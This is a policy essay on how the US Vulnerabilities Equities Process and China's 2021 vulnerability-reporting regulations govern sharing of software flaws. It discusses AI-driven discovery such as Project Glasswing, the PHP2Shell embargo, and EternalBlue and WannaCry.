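# How US and Chinese rules on software flaws limit the sharing of AI cyber findings

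## Software flaws, who learns of them, and what AI has changed

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do something the maker did not intend, such as read a private database or take over a machine. Whoever finds one can report it to the maker for repair or keep quiet and use it to break in. This choice is awkward for governments because they must defend networks that run on commercial software and they also hack foreign networks that run on the same software.

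The United States and China each have rules on who learns of software flaws. American officials use a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to review the flaws their agencies know about, and they keep some of them secret. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Both governments settled on these rules before AI systems were able to find thousands of flaws, as they can now.

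### From discovery to patch

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, show how software flaws are usually handled and several ways the process can go wrong. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, were in the code for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. But the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, admits that it found one of the two flaws in 2024 and then stalled, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). The foundation is the vendor in this case, meaning the company or project that makes the affected product and can patch it.

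The new element in 2026 was an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to break in. With help from AI, the security team Calif built working exploits and took its results to the foundation. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the vendor privately and publishes once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. Until then, everyone who knows is supposed to respect an embargo.

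The foundation released its patches on 21 October 2026, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. By then the embargo had already broken. Chainguard, a company that distributes secured builds of open-source software, had shipped fixes early, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this by pointing to reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that the reports Lorenc relied on are unreliable and that shipping early was wrong. If attackers were trying the flaws on 17 October, they had four days to target almost every server running PHP before the foundation released its patches.

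A zero-day is a vulnerability the vendor does not yet know of, so no patch exists. It is valuable because it gives that kind of head start. PHP2Shell does not fit the term well, because the vendor had known about one half of it for two years. During that time, users were no safer than if the vendor had not known.

Once a flaw is public, an authorised organisation usually gives it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Speakers at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July repeatedly pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but not how dangerous it is or whether anyone should fix it before others.

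Publication also helps attackers, because a patch shows them where the flaw was. Hacktron AI, an AI research agent, found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust software, without human direction. Google's threat analysts saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The analysts suspect that attackers now find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a product than to hunt for zero-days.

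### Why a government might want to keep one

A week after the PHP patches, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and getting into a network with ties to the US government. The network's defenders needed a patch two years earlier, and the lack of one helped the hackers.

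Suppose a US or Chinese intelligence agency had worked out the exploit in 2025. It could have told the foundation, which would have made hospitals, banks and ministries at home safer, or it could have said nothing and read the files of foreign ministries whose sites run on PHP. It could not have done both for long, because PHP has one set of patches and the same repair would protect servers in both countries.

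A government's stake, or "equity", in keeping a flaw secret so it can be used for spying or attack is usually called offensive equity. The government can lose that stake without warning, because the vendor may patch the flaw for its own reasons or someone else may find it independently, which specialists call rediscovery. If a hostile intelligence service rediscovers the flaw, the agency that kept it secret has left its own country open to break-ins by that service.

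### Five kinds of finding

AI work on security yields other things besides flaws, and a government would give up something different by sharing each of them.

The simplest kind of finding is a specific mistake in one product's code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement for a programme described below, gives the example of a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A rival that learned of such a flaw could patch its own machines or attack unpatched ones elsewhere. The government that shared the flaw would lose only that one tool.

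A working exploit is more useful than knowledge of the flaw it exploits because it saves the recipient the hard part of the work, as the two years between the PHP bugs and the PHP exploits suggest. It also reveals the techniques used. Anthropic's model chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control. Someone who studied that chain could try the same techniques on unrelated flaws.

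A sharer may also want to protect its search method, which includes the model, the prompts and the surrounding tools (the "harness") that help the model find flaws. A rival with a good method could find flaws the sharer doesn't know about, including some in the sharer's own systems, as well as flaws the sharer was keeping secret. How much of a method is secret varies a lot. Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in the Apache project's ActiveMQ software that attackers later exploited, prompted Anthropic's Claude lightly and gave it a test target on the network to check its ideas against. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes him describing the work as "80% Claude". With a method like that, there is little to protect beyond access to the model. At the CVE forum, Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA put more weight on the harness, and if she is right, there is more to protect.

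A capability finding is a result about how well an AI system can find or exploit flaws, as distinct from the flaws themselves. For example, Claude Opus 5.5, with no safeguards applied, completed 34 of 50 tasks on a test called CyScenarioBench, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Nobody can use that score to break into a system, but a rival would learn from it what is attainable and roughly how far ahead or behind it is, which may change how much it spends. If the model belonged to an intelligence service, the rival might also guess how many flaws the service has stockpiled.

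The last kind of information is the incident report, which records who used which flaw against whom, and when. Google's account of the six groups exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw is an example. Such reports help other victims look for the same intruders. They also show the intruders that someone detected them, and something about how, so a state that reports an attack to the suspected attacker reveals part of what its monitoring can detect.

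### How many flaws AI is finding

By Google's count, vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data, counted 93,450 CVEs for the year by 9 November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Microsoft's monthly security update covered 622 vulnerabilities in July, three times the record set in June, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

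AI's contribution to this rise is harder to measure. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, found in May that disclosures were up 563% year over year for Google's Chrome browser and 157% for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. He thought AI was the most likely cause but did not attribute the whole rise to it. He counted only 1,061 flaws explicitly credited to AI in the first half of 2026. His other ratios imply about 35,000 CVEs in that period, so the credited share is about 3%. The share found with AI is probably higher, since finders often do not mention their tools.

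### Project Glasswing

The best-documented source of AI findings is Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic did not want to release it generally. It gave early access to eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries and in sectors such as power, water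 and healthcare. Every launch partner that Anthropic named is American, and Anthropic said at the launch that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

The partners search their own code. In October, Anthropic reported that they had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. It based that total on a survey of some of the partners and expects the true figure to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot inspect these flaws. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws that a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products appear in no public record.

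Anthropic separately searches open-source software and publishes running totals for this work. According to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), a model first produces a candidate flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the project. Other reports go to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them raw. Human checking is the slowest step, and Anthropic has not yet had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed.

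For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic posts a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the written details. Nobody can work back from the string to the details, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the string and check that it matches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure window closes. VulnCheck describes 7,349 findings as "made public" on this ledger, but for many of them the public part is little more than a hash, a date and a severity rating.

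### Why the counts disagree

Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings by the time VulnCheck published its half-year analysis in July. VulnCheck could trace 126 published CVEs to those findings and knew of one that attackers had exploited. All three numbers have since grown.

| | VulnCheck's July report | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic | 126 | 442 |
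| Of those, known to have been exploited | 1 | 2 |

The numbers fall from row to row only partly because some findings turned out to be worthless. The rows also measure different things. Findings in the top row are candidates, which Anthropic defines as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that nobody has checked yet. A flaw gets a CVE only after a human confirms it and someone with the authority to do so publishes a record, and maintainers often ship a fix without asking for one. An exploited flaw is one that somebody has caught attackers using.

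Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by 2 November and judged 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws. VulnCheck uses a lower figure for fixes, 217. Cornelißen found that 217 is the number of flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. The larger number is the better measure, but it is still small. Schneier had complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

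The 94.2% figure also somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. It covers only about a sixth of the candidates, and it counts as valid both flaws that others had already reported and flaws the maintainers do not intend to fix. Review also lowered many of the model's severity ratings. In an earlier check of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, Anthropic reported that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the rating. The results were worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess.

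In one of its criticisms, VulnCheck appears to have misread a rise in entries marked as duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. It took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise mostly reflects Anthropic's record-keeping.

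### How many of them attackers use

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives the broadest figure on how often flaws found with AI are exploited. Garrity merged his list of flaws credited to Anthropic with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. He then checked the 1,061 AI-attributed flaws in the merged list against VulnCheck's catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Fourteen matched, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities in the same half-year. Garrity concluded that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be exploited than others, and that the technology has so far helped defenders more than attackers.

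The figure is early because Glasswing began in April and the comparable programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so most of the flaws they found had been public for a few weeks at most when the half-year ended. The median exploited flaw took 80 days from publication to reach VulnCheck's catalogue. In the November count, two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic had been exploited, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS. That rate is even lower, but many of those flaws were also published recently.

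A bigger limit for questions about governments is that Garrity could only count disclosed flaws. If an intelligence service used AI to find a flaw and kept it secret, the flaw has no CVE number, and if the service exploits it carefully, it will not appear in a catalogue of exploited flaws either. The 1.3% is therefore decent evidence about the flaws that defenders report but almost none about the flaws that states hold. Officials in Washington and Beijing would both like to know what the other side has found, how it searches and how good its models are. But each government also has offensive cyber interests to protect, so it is unclear what either would reveal to the other.

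## The American position: review each flaw and keep some secret

When an American agency learns of a zero-day, a board of ten departments and agencies normally decides whether to keep it secret, rather than the agency's hackers alone. This procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. Some of the board's members mainly spy, while others mainly protect networks or look after the economy. By default, the board tells the vendor about the flaw. It can also keep the flaw secret for use in hacking operations, but it must then review that decision every year.

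### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, then White House Cybersecurity Coordinator, gave the fullest official defence of this arrangement in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing to Do* (2017). He had earlier run the hacking unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), an agency that both spies on foreign communications and helps defend government networks. He argued that agencies need ways into foreign machines to find out who is behind an attack, gather evidence of crimes and respond. Agencies often get in through flaws in commercial software.

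Michael Daniel, who held the same post under President Obama, had already made a similar case in *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014). He warned that an agency that disclosed a flaw might lose intelligence about a terrorist plot or the theft of American technology, or even the chance to discover worse flaws that other hackers were using against American networks.

Joyce called disclosing everything "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since rivals would keep looking for flaws and using them. He added that the United States cannot see what its rivals have found, so its disclosures would probably fix different flaws from the ones they exploit. This second claim matters because keeping a flaw secret adds little danger for Americans only if rivals rarely find the same one. Joyce gave no figure for how often they do.

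Neither official wanted to keep most flaws secret. Daniel reasoned that Americans depend on the internet at least as much as anyone else, and that even the country's ability to project power abroad depends on it.

Defenders also think a mixed board decides better than the hackers would. An intelligence agency benefits from a flaw it keeps secret, while hospitals and banks bear much of the risk. Officials from the Treasury or the Department of Homeland Security have more reason to bring up those risks. The offensive side does not always want secrecy either. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor.

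Some people with an intelligence background think the process already discloses too much. *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (Hackett, 2016) summarises an essay by Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, two intelligence agency veterans who had founded security consultancies. They argued that American hackers already work under more restrictions than their competitors. They added that as more messages become encrypted, agencies can often read them only by breaking into the sender's or recipient's device. Tait and Aitel also thought the VEP was partly public relations and partly guesswork.

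### From a secret policy to a public charter

The government adopted the first version of the process in 2010 as a classified policy, but for about three years most agencies did not follow it. In *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* (2025), Daniel tells the journalist Kim Zetter that the NSA internally reviewed the flaws it found but did not bring them to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president.

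The public learned of the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw had been in the code for two years when security researchers found it in 2014. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for most of that time and had used it to collect intelligence. The government denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that it had a procedure for such cases that favoured disclosure. The National Security Council said that April that agencies should disclose flaws unless there is a clear national security or law enforcement need (*NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities*, 2014).

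Daniel followed on 28 April with nine questions he wanted answered before an agency kept a flaw secret. Four were about danger at home: how widely the core internet, critical infrastructure and government systems used the affected product, how much risk the unpatched flaw posed, what harm a hostile state or criminals could do with it, and whether American officials would notice someone exploiting it. Three were about need: how badly the agency wanted the intelligence, whether it could get it some other way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. Daniel also asked how likely someone else was to discover the flaw, and whether anyone could patch it or reduce the harm. He stressed that there were "no hard and fast rules".

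In *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2014) welcomed the openness but took the statement to imply a weaker policy than the president's review group had recommended. The group had advised in December 2013 that agencies use zero-days only in rare cases and only briefly.

A lawsuit forced the government to release the 2010 charter in 2016. Civil liberties groups complained that only government agencies had a say and that nobody outside those agencies oversaw them. The United States Government (2017) published a new charter in November 2017, six months after criminals' use of a stolen NSA tool became a worldwide scandal. The new charter names the agencies that take part and gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

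The 2017 charter is still the latest public version, but a president can change it without Congress. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zetter he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless they had a reason to disclose it. Congress has written only some reporting duties into law. One requires each intelligence agency to tell the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days of significantly changing how it decides which flaws to submit for review.

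### How a flaw moves through the process

The NSA serves as the secretariat, so it receives submissions, circulates them and keeps the records. A White House official directs the process. The Equities Review Board makes the decisions, and it meets monthly, or sooner if something is urgent. Its members come from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The NSA takes part under the Defense Department and sends people from both its spying and defensive sides.

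Under the 2017 charter, a flaw goes through these steps:

1. An agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" covers anything found since 16 February 2010, the date of the original policy. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is. A badly configured machine does not count as a vulnerability.
2. The agency sends the NSA a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or restrict. It has to do this as soon as practicable.
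3. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day.
4. Any agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree with the recommendation or object.
5. If an agency objects, those involved have seven business days to try to reach agreement.
6. If they fail, the board decides by consensus, or by majority vote where it cannot reach one.
7. An agency with a stake can contest the result, which sends the case to more senior officials.
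8. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible.
9. If the decision is to restrict, the board reviews the flaw every year until the government discloses it, it becomes public, or someone fixes it.

A disputed flaw can therefore be ready for the board 13 business days after submission, but it may then have to wait for the monthly meeting. If the government learns that criminals or foreign hackers are exploiting a flaw it has kept secret, members have only one business day to decide whether to disclose it, according to Zetter.

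All of these deadlines start when an agency submits a flaw. The charter doesn't set a number of days for submitting it, so an agency that spent months working out what the flaw could do before submitting it would not miss any of the deadlines.

The NSA is in an awkward position because it probably has the most use for secret flaws and also handles the paperwork. It cannot outvote the rest of the board, and the defensive agencies see each submission, but outsiders cannot tell how often these checks matter. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of government secrecy, told Zetter that the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, in how many the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many follow an appeal.

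### What the board weighs

The charter sorts the considerations into four groups, of which the defensive group is the longest. In that group, members consider how widely people use the product, how hard the flaw is to exploit, how likely attackers are to find or acquire it, and whether the vendor is likely to fix it. They also consider whether enough people would install a patch to make up for what attackers would learn from it. Attackers can now learn more from a patch because they have AI to study it.

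The second group covers intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. Members consider how useful the flaw has been or could be, whether it works against high-priority targets, whether agencies have another way to gain access, and whether disclosing it would expose an intelligence source or method. The other two groups cover the damage to relations with industry and with foreign governments if it came out that the United States had known about the flaw.

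The charter assigns no weights to any of this. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that anyone could calculate the risk reliably. She told Zetter that even Microsoft finds it hard to judge the risk from many of its own vulnerabilities, because other companies build its code into medical devices, banking machines and infrastructure that it cannot count. Tait and Aitel have a similar doubt about the board's judgement, although they worry about the flaws that agencies give up rather than the ones they keep. The board's advantage over the hackers is therefore mostly that it considers more interests, and it's less clear that its estimates are any good.

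### Options short of telling the vendor

The charter gives the board several options between telling the vendor and telling nobody. They are the closest thing in American policy to a list of ways to share a flaw partially.

The board can give selected organisations a mitigation, meaning a way to protect themselves, without revealing the flaw. For example, it might advise power companies to block a certain kind of network traffic. But the companies, and anyone else who obtained the advice, would learn roughly where to look for the flaw.

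Agencies can also tell American and allied government bodies about the flaw at a classified level. Those bodies can then protect their own sensitive networks while the exploit keeps working elsewhere. The vendor ships no patch, so ordinary users everywhere stay exposed, including those in allied countries. The recipients must keep the secret and be unlikely to use the flaw against the United States.

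A third option is to tell the vendor by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain. Passing a tip through an outside researcher would presumably qualify, and it would hide the government's part in the discovery. Finally, the board can restrict how American agencies use the flaw, which lowers the risk that a target will notice it but protects nobody outside the government.

None of these options was written with a rival in mind, and they are hard to apply to one. If American agencies were using a flaw to enter Chinese networks, sending Beijing a mitigation would end that access about as surely as a patch would. If the agencies had no use for the flaw, they would lose little by sending the mitigation, but they would also have little reason not to tell the vendor, whose patch would normally reach Chinese users too. The mitigation would be most useful where no patch was coming soon,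 for instance because the vendor had gone out of business.

### What never reaches the board

The charter makes exceptions to the normal review for flaws that come with restrictions from a private or foreign partner, and for sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex.

The private restrictions are typically non-disclosure agreements. Zetter explains that a company selling a zero-day to the government will want one if it also plans to sell the flaw to others. Exempting these flaws from review is troubling because the government knows that other buyers may have them, which is normally a good reason to get a flaw fixed. The foreign restrictions arise when an allied intelligence service shares a flaw under an agreement that limits what the United States may do with it. Without this exception, allies might share less, since an American board could vote to disclose the flaws they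 shared.

An agency that holds an exempt flaw must log it and report it to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many such flaws each agency has. So an agency that wants to avoid a review has some incentive to buy a flaw under a restrictive contract rather than find one itself. No public information shows how often that happens.

A bigger gap has opened since AI companies began finding flaws in large numbers. The VEP applies when the government learns of a flaw. A flaw that Anthropic finds doesn't enter the process just because Anthropic knows about it, and the company decides whom to tell and when. By early November 2026, Anthropic had sent maintainers about 130 times as many reports as the number of flaws the US government disclosed through the VEP in fiscal 2023.

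A private finding could still reach the government. An agency that discovers a zero-day with an AI model ought to submit it for review like any other flaw. Agencies may do more of this now, because an executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). A laboratory could also tell the government about a flaw it has found, perhaps through Gold Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle's members include the director of the NSA, according to the law firm Steptoe.

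If the vendor does not yet know about a flaw, the flaw meets the charter's test and should go to the board. If the laboratory has already told the vendor, the flaw counts as publicly known and falls outside the process, even though a patch may be months away. The VEP would not stop an agency from exploiting it before then. This loophole was fairly small in 2017, when agencies found or bought most of the flaws they held. It covers many more flaws now, with thousands reported and waiting for repair. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change because AI will find so many more flaws.

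### The published figures

When Joyce published the charter in 2017, he promised an annual report with figures and predicted that it would disprove talk of "massive stockpiles". The first figures came out about seven years later, when Senator Wyden released a one-page document from the intelligence agencies. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were first-time submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The number that vendors patched is "unknown" because the agencies do not collect that information.

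The document does not give the number of flaws the government kept, and the law does not require it to. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), the intelligence committees receive a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted, how many the government disclosed and how many were exempt from review. Committee members can use these figures to estimate by subtraction how many flaws the board kept. The public part has to include only the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to have been patched, which is not enough for voters to make the same estimate. The law requires a report every year, but no public appendix for a later year appears to exist as of early December 2026.

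Officials have often claimed they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. Admiral Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, put the agency's share at 91%. If the 29 first-time disclosures in 2023 were 90% of new submissions, the board kept about three new flaws that year. Zetter cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND in which one set of zero-days generally lasted seven years or more before anyone disclosed or accidentally removed them. If the board kept three flaws a year and each lasted seven years, it would hold roughly 20 at a time.

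That is close to an estimate Healey gave at the Defcon hacker conference in August 2016. From interviews, public documents and budget information, he concluded that the NSA's stock was probably in the dozens. He had expected hundreds, and most of his audience had guessed hundreds too. He had only "moderate confidence" in the result.

The ten reconsidered flaws fit the 90% figure less well. If the board kept only three flaws a year, it released more than three years' worth at once. 2023 may have been an unusual year. If it was typical and the stock of secret flaws was not shrinking, the board must have kept at least ten new ones, which means it disclosed at most three-quarters of new submissions at the first review. The 90% figure could still be right if it includes flaws that agencies used for years before disclosing them, but it would then be much less reassuring to anyone who ran the software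 during those years. Moussouris pointed out that at each earlier review of the ten, the board must have concluded that the risk had not grown enough for agencies to stop using them.

All of these estimates leave out the exempt flaws. I find "dozens" more plausible than "thousands", but the published evidence isn't enough to be sure.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

A small stock of secret flaws can still do enormous damage, because a single flaw in Windows affects a large part of the world's computers. The NSA exploited one such flaw for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue, which a former NSA hacker compared to "fishing with dynamite", according to Arkansas Online.

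Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* (2017), recounts what former employees told The Washington Post about the NSA's EternalBlue exploit. Early versions crashed so many machines that staff called it EternalBlueScreen. Hackers at first needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target, a kind of limit on use that the 2017 charter later listed as an option. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One employee feared that if a target noticed the exploit and reused it, the whole Defense Department would be vulnerable, but the agency kept the flaw secret.

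In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools, and in January 2017 it offered dozens more for sale. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. A month later the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May attackers used a modified version of it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their files and demanded payment. Fortune (2017) reported that WannaCry reached at least 150 countries. Some hospitals turned patients away, and banks and telephone companies shut down computers.

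Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed the NSA for stockpiling the flaw and compared the leak to thieves taking Tomahawk missiles from the US military. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), he called for an international agreement requiring governments to report vulnerabilities to vendors rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them.

The episode is also evidence against the VEP itself. The security writer Bruce Schneier inferred from the five years of use that the NSA had probably found the flaw after the 2010 policy began. He noted in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* (2017) that the flaw stayed unpatched even though many critical American systems ran the vulnerable software. This may be partly because the NSA was reviewing its own flaws until about 2013. But the White House said that it had revived the wider process in the spring of 2014.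 After that, either the other agencies agreed to keep EternalBlue secret or the NSA did not bring it to them.

Microsoft had a patch ready two months before WannaCry, and Smith acknowledged that many computers remained unpatched. Defenders can cite both facts, but the government warned Microsoft only after the theft. A former senior official told the Post that the exploits' intelligence value had already fallen by the time the government decided to alert vendors. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, criticised the government for handling the matter quietly, because no senior official told the public how serious the flaw was.

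A second reply is that the government has learned from the case. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw it had found only weeks earlier. Fox Business' *National Security Agency tips off Microsoft to major security flaw* (2020) cites an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future who thought the disclosure probably reflected the 2017 changes. That may be right, but one disclosure is weak evidence, since the NSA says it was disclosing most flaws long before 2017.

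The leaked tools offer better support for the defenders. *Entries Tagged "NSA"* (Schneier, 2017) reports that they exploited eight Windows vulnerabilities. If the thieves took the tools in 2012 or 2013, as the files suggest, Microsoft had already patched three of the eight. It patched another in 2014 after someone found attackers using it. The remaining four, including the one EternalBlue used, stayed unpatched until the NSA reported them in early 2017. So for at least three years, nobody else told Microsoft about four of the five flaws that were zero-days at the time of the theft, which is roughly what Joyce's argument about overlap would predict.

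But an attacker who found one of the four would also have kept quiet, and at least one group outside the NSA did have some of the tools. In 2019 the security firm Symantec found that Buckeye, a hacking group with suspected links to Chinese intelligence, had used NSA-linked exploits about a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked them (The Hacker News, *nsa hacking tools*, 2019). Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, the NSA exposed the exploits by using them, and Buckeye didn't need to rediscover the flaws or steal from the NSA's stores.

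## The Chinese position: report to the state first

Chinese rules require a vendor that learns of a flaw in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, usually well before the vendor has a patch. The American process starts later, when a government agency learns of a flaw.

The rules are formally called the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities. MIIT issued them on 12 July 2021 together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They took effect on 1 September 2021.

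### What vendors must report

*Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, reprints a machine translation of all sixteen articles of the regulation. The translation is rough in places, but it agrees on the main duties with the Chinese wording. *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评* (段 and 解, 2021), by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, sets out that wording in a table.

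Article 2 applies the rules to vendors of hardware and software, network operators, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes flaws. The law firm Garrigues warns clients in *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* (2021) that "network operator" covers most companies that run computers on a network.

Vendors have the heaviest duties, most of them in Article 7. When a vendor learns of a flaw in its product, it must immediately verify the flaw and assess how much harm it could do. If the flaw is in another company's component, the vendor must tell that company at once. The vendor must report the flaw to MIIT's vulnerability-sharing platform within two days. It must also patch the flaw in good time, warn affected users and help them apply the fix.

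The report must give the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could cause, and how widespread that harm could be. Article 7 does not require an exploit, which gives some protection, although skilled attackers can often write their own.

MIIT's platform sends each report simultaneously to the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) and to a national centre that circulates security warnings. The rules do not limit what these bodies may do with the reports. According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*, the Atlantic Council has found that the information also reaches state-sponsored hackers.

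Article 7's only fixed deadline is for reporting flaws to the ministry. A 2019 draft, translated into English by Stanford's DigiChina project (*Translation*, 2019), also set deadlines for patches. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) objected that these would force vendors to fix flaws in the order they arrived rather than by how dangerous they were. The final version requires only timely repair. This probably leads to better patching decisions, but it also means a vendor can more easily get into trouble for reporting late than for patching late.

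It is less clear when the two days begin. Garrigues counts from the moment the vendor detects the flaw, but a vendor may need more than two days to find out whether a report is correct. AI makes this harder. Curl's maintainers rejected more than half of the published reports from Anthropic's scanner, and a Chinese vendor that received similar reports would have to choose between forwarding them unverified and risking missing the deadline. In 2022, Scott and colleagues already doubted that MIIT could handle the volume of reports the rules seemed to demand.

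A vendor that fails to report gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. Under the 2021 penalties, a company that refused, or whose failure caused serious harm, faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (very roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and the manager responsible faced a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. These fines are small for a large technology company, which has more reason to worry about its relations with the government.

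### Independent researchers do not have to report

Many English-language accounts give the impression that anyone in China who finds a flaw must report it to the government. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a mandate on "civilian companies and researchers". The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes the two-day reporting duty as also covering other parties in China that discover flaws. The Record describes it as covering any business operating in the country.

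The two-day reporting duty in Article 7, however, binds only vendors. Article 6 encourages other people to tell the vendor about flaws they find. Article 10 encourages them to report to official databases as well, including MIIT's and that of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) has an English table that lists the two-day report among vendors' legal obligations and reports from other people under "encouraged activities". Article 8 requires a bank, for example, to fix a flaw it discovers in its own network, but not to report the flaw to MIIT.

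This correction makes only a limited practical difference. If a researcher tells a Chinese router company about a flaw, the company has two days to report it to the ministry, so the ministry should learn of it within days anyway. Many Chinese researchers also work for large technology companies, which are vendors themselves. If one of these companies finds a flaw in open-source code that it uses in its own products, Article 7 appears to apply, because those products share the flaw.

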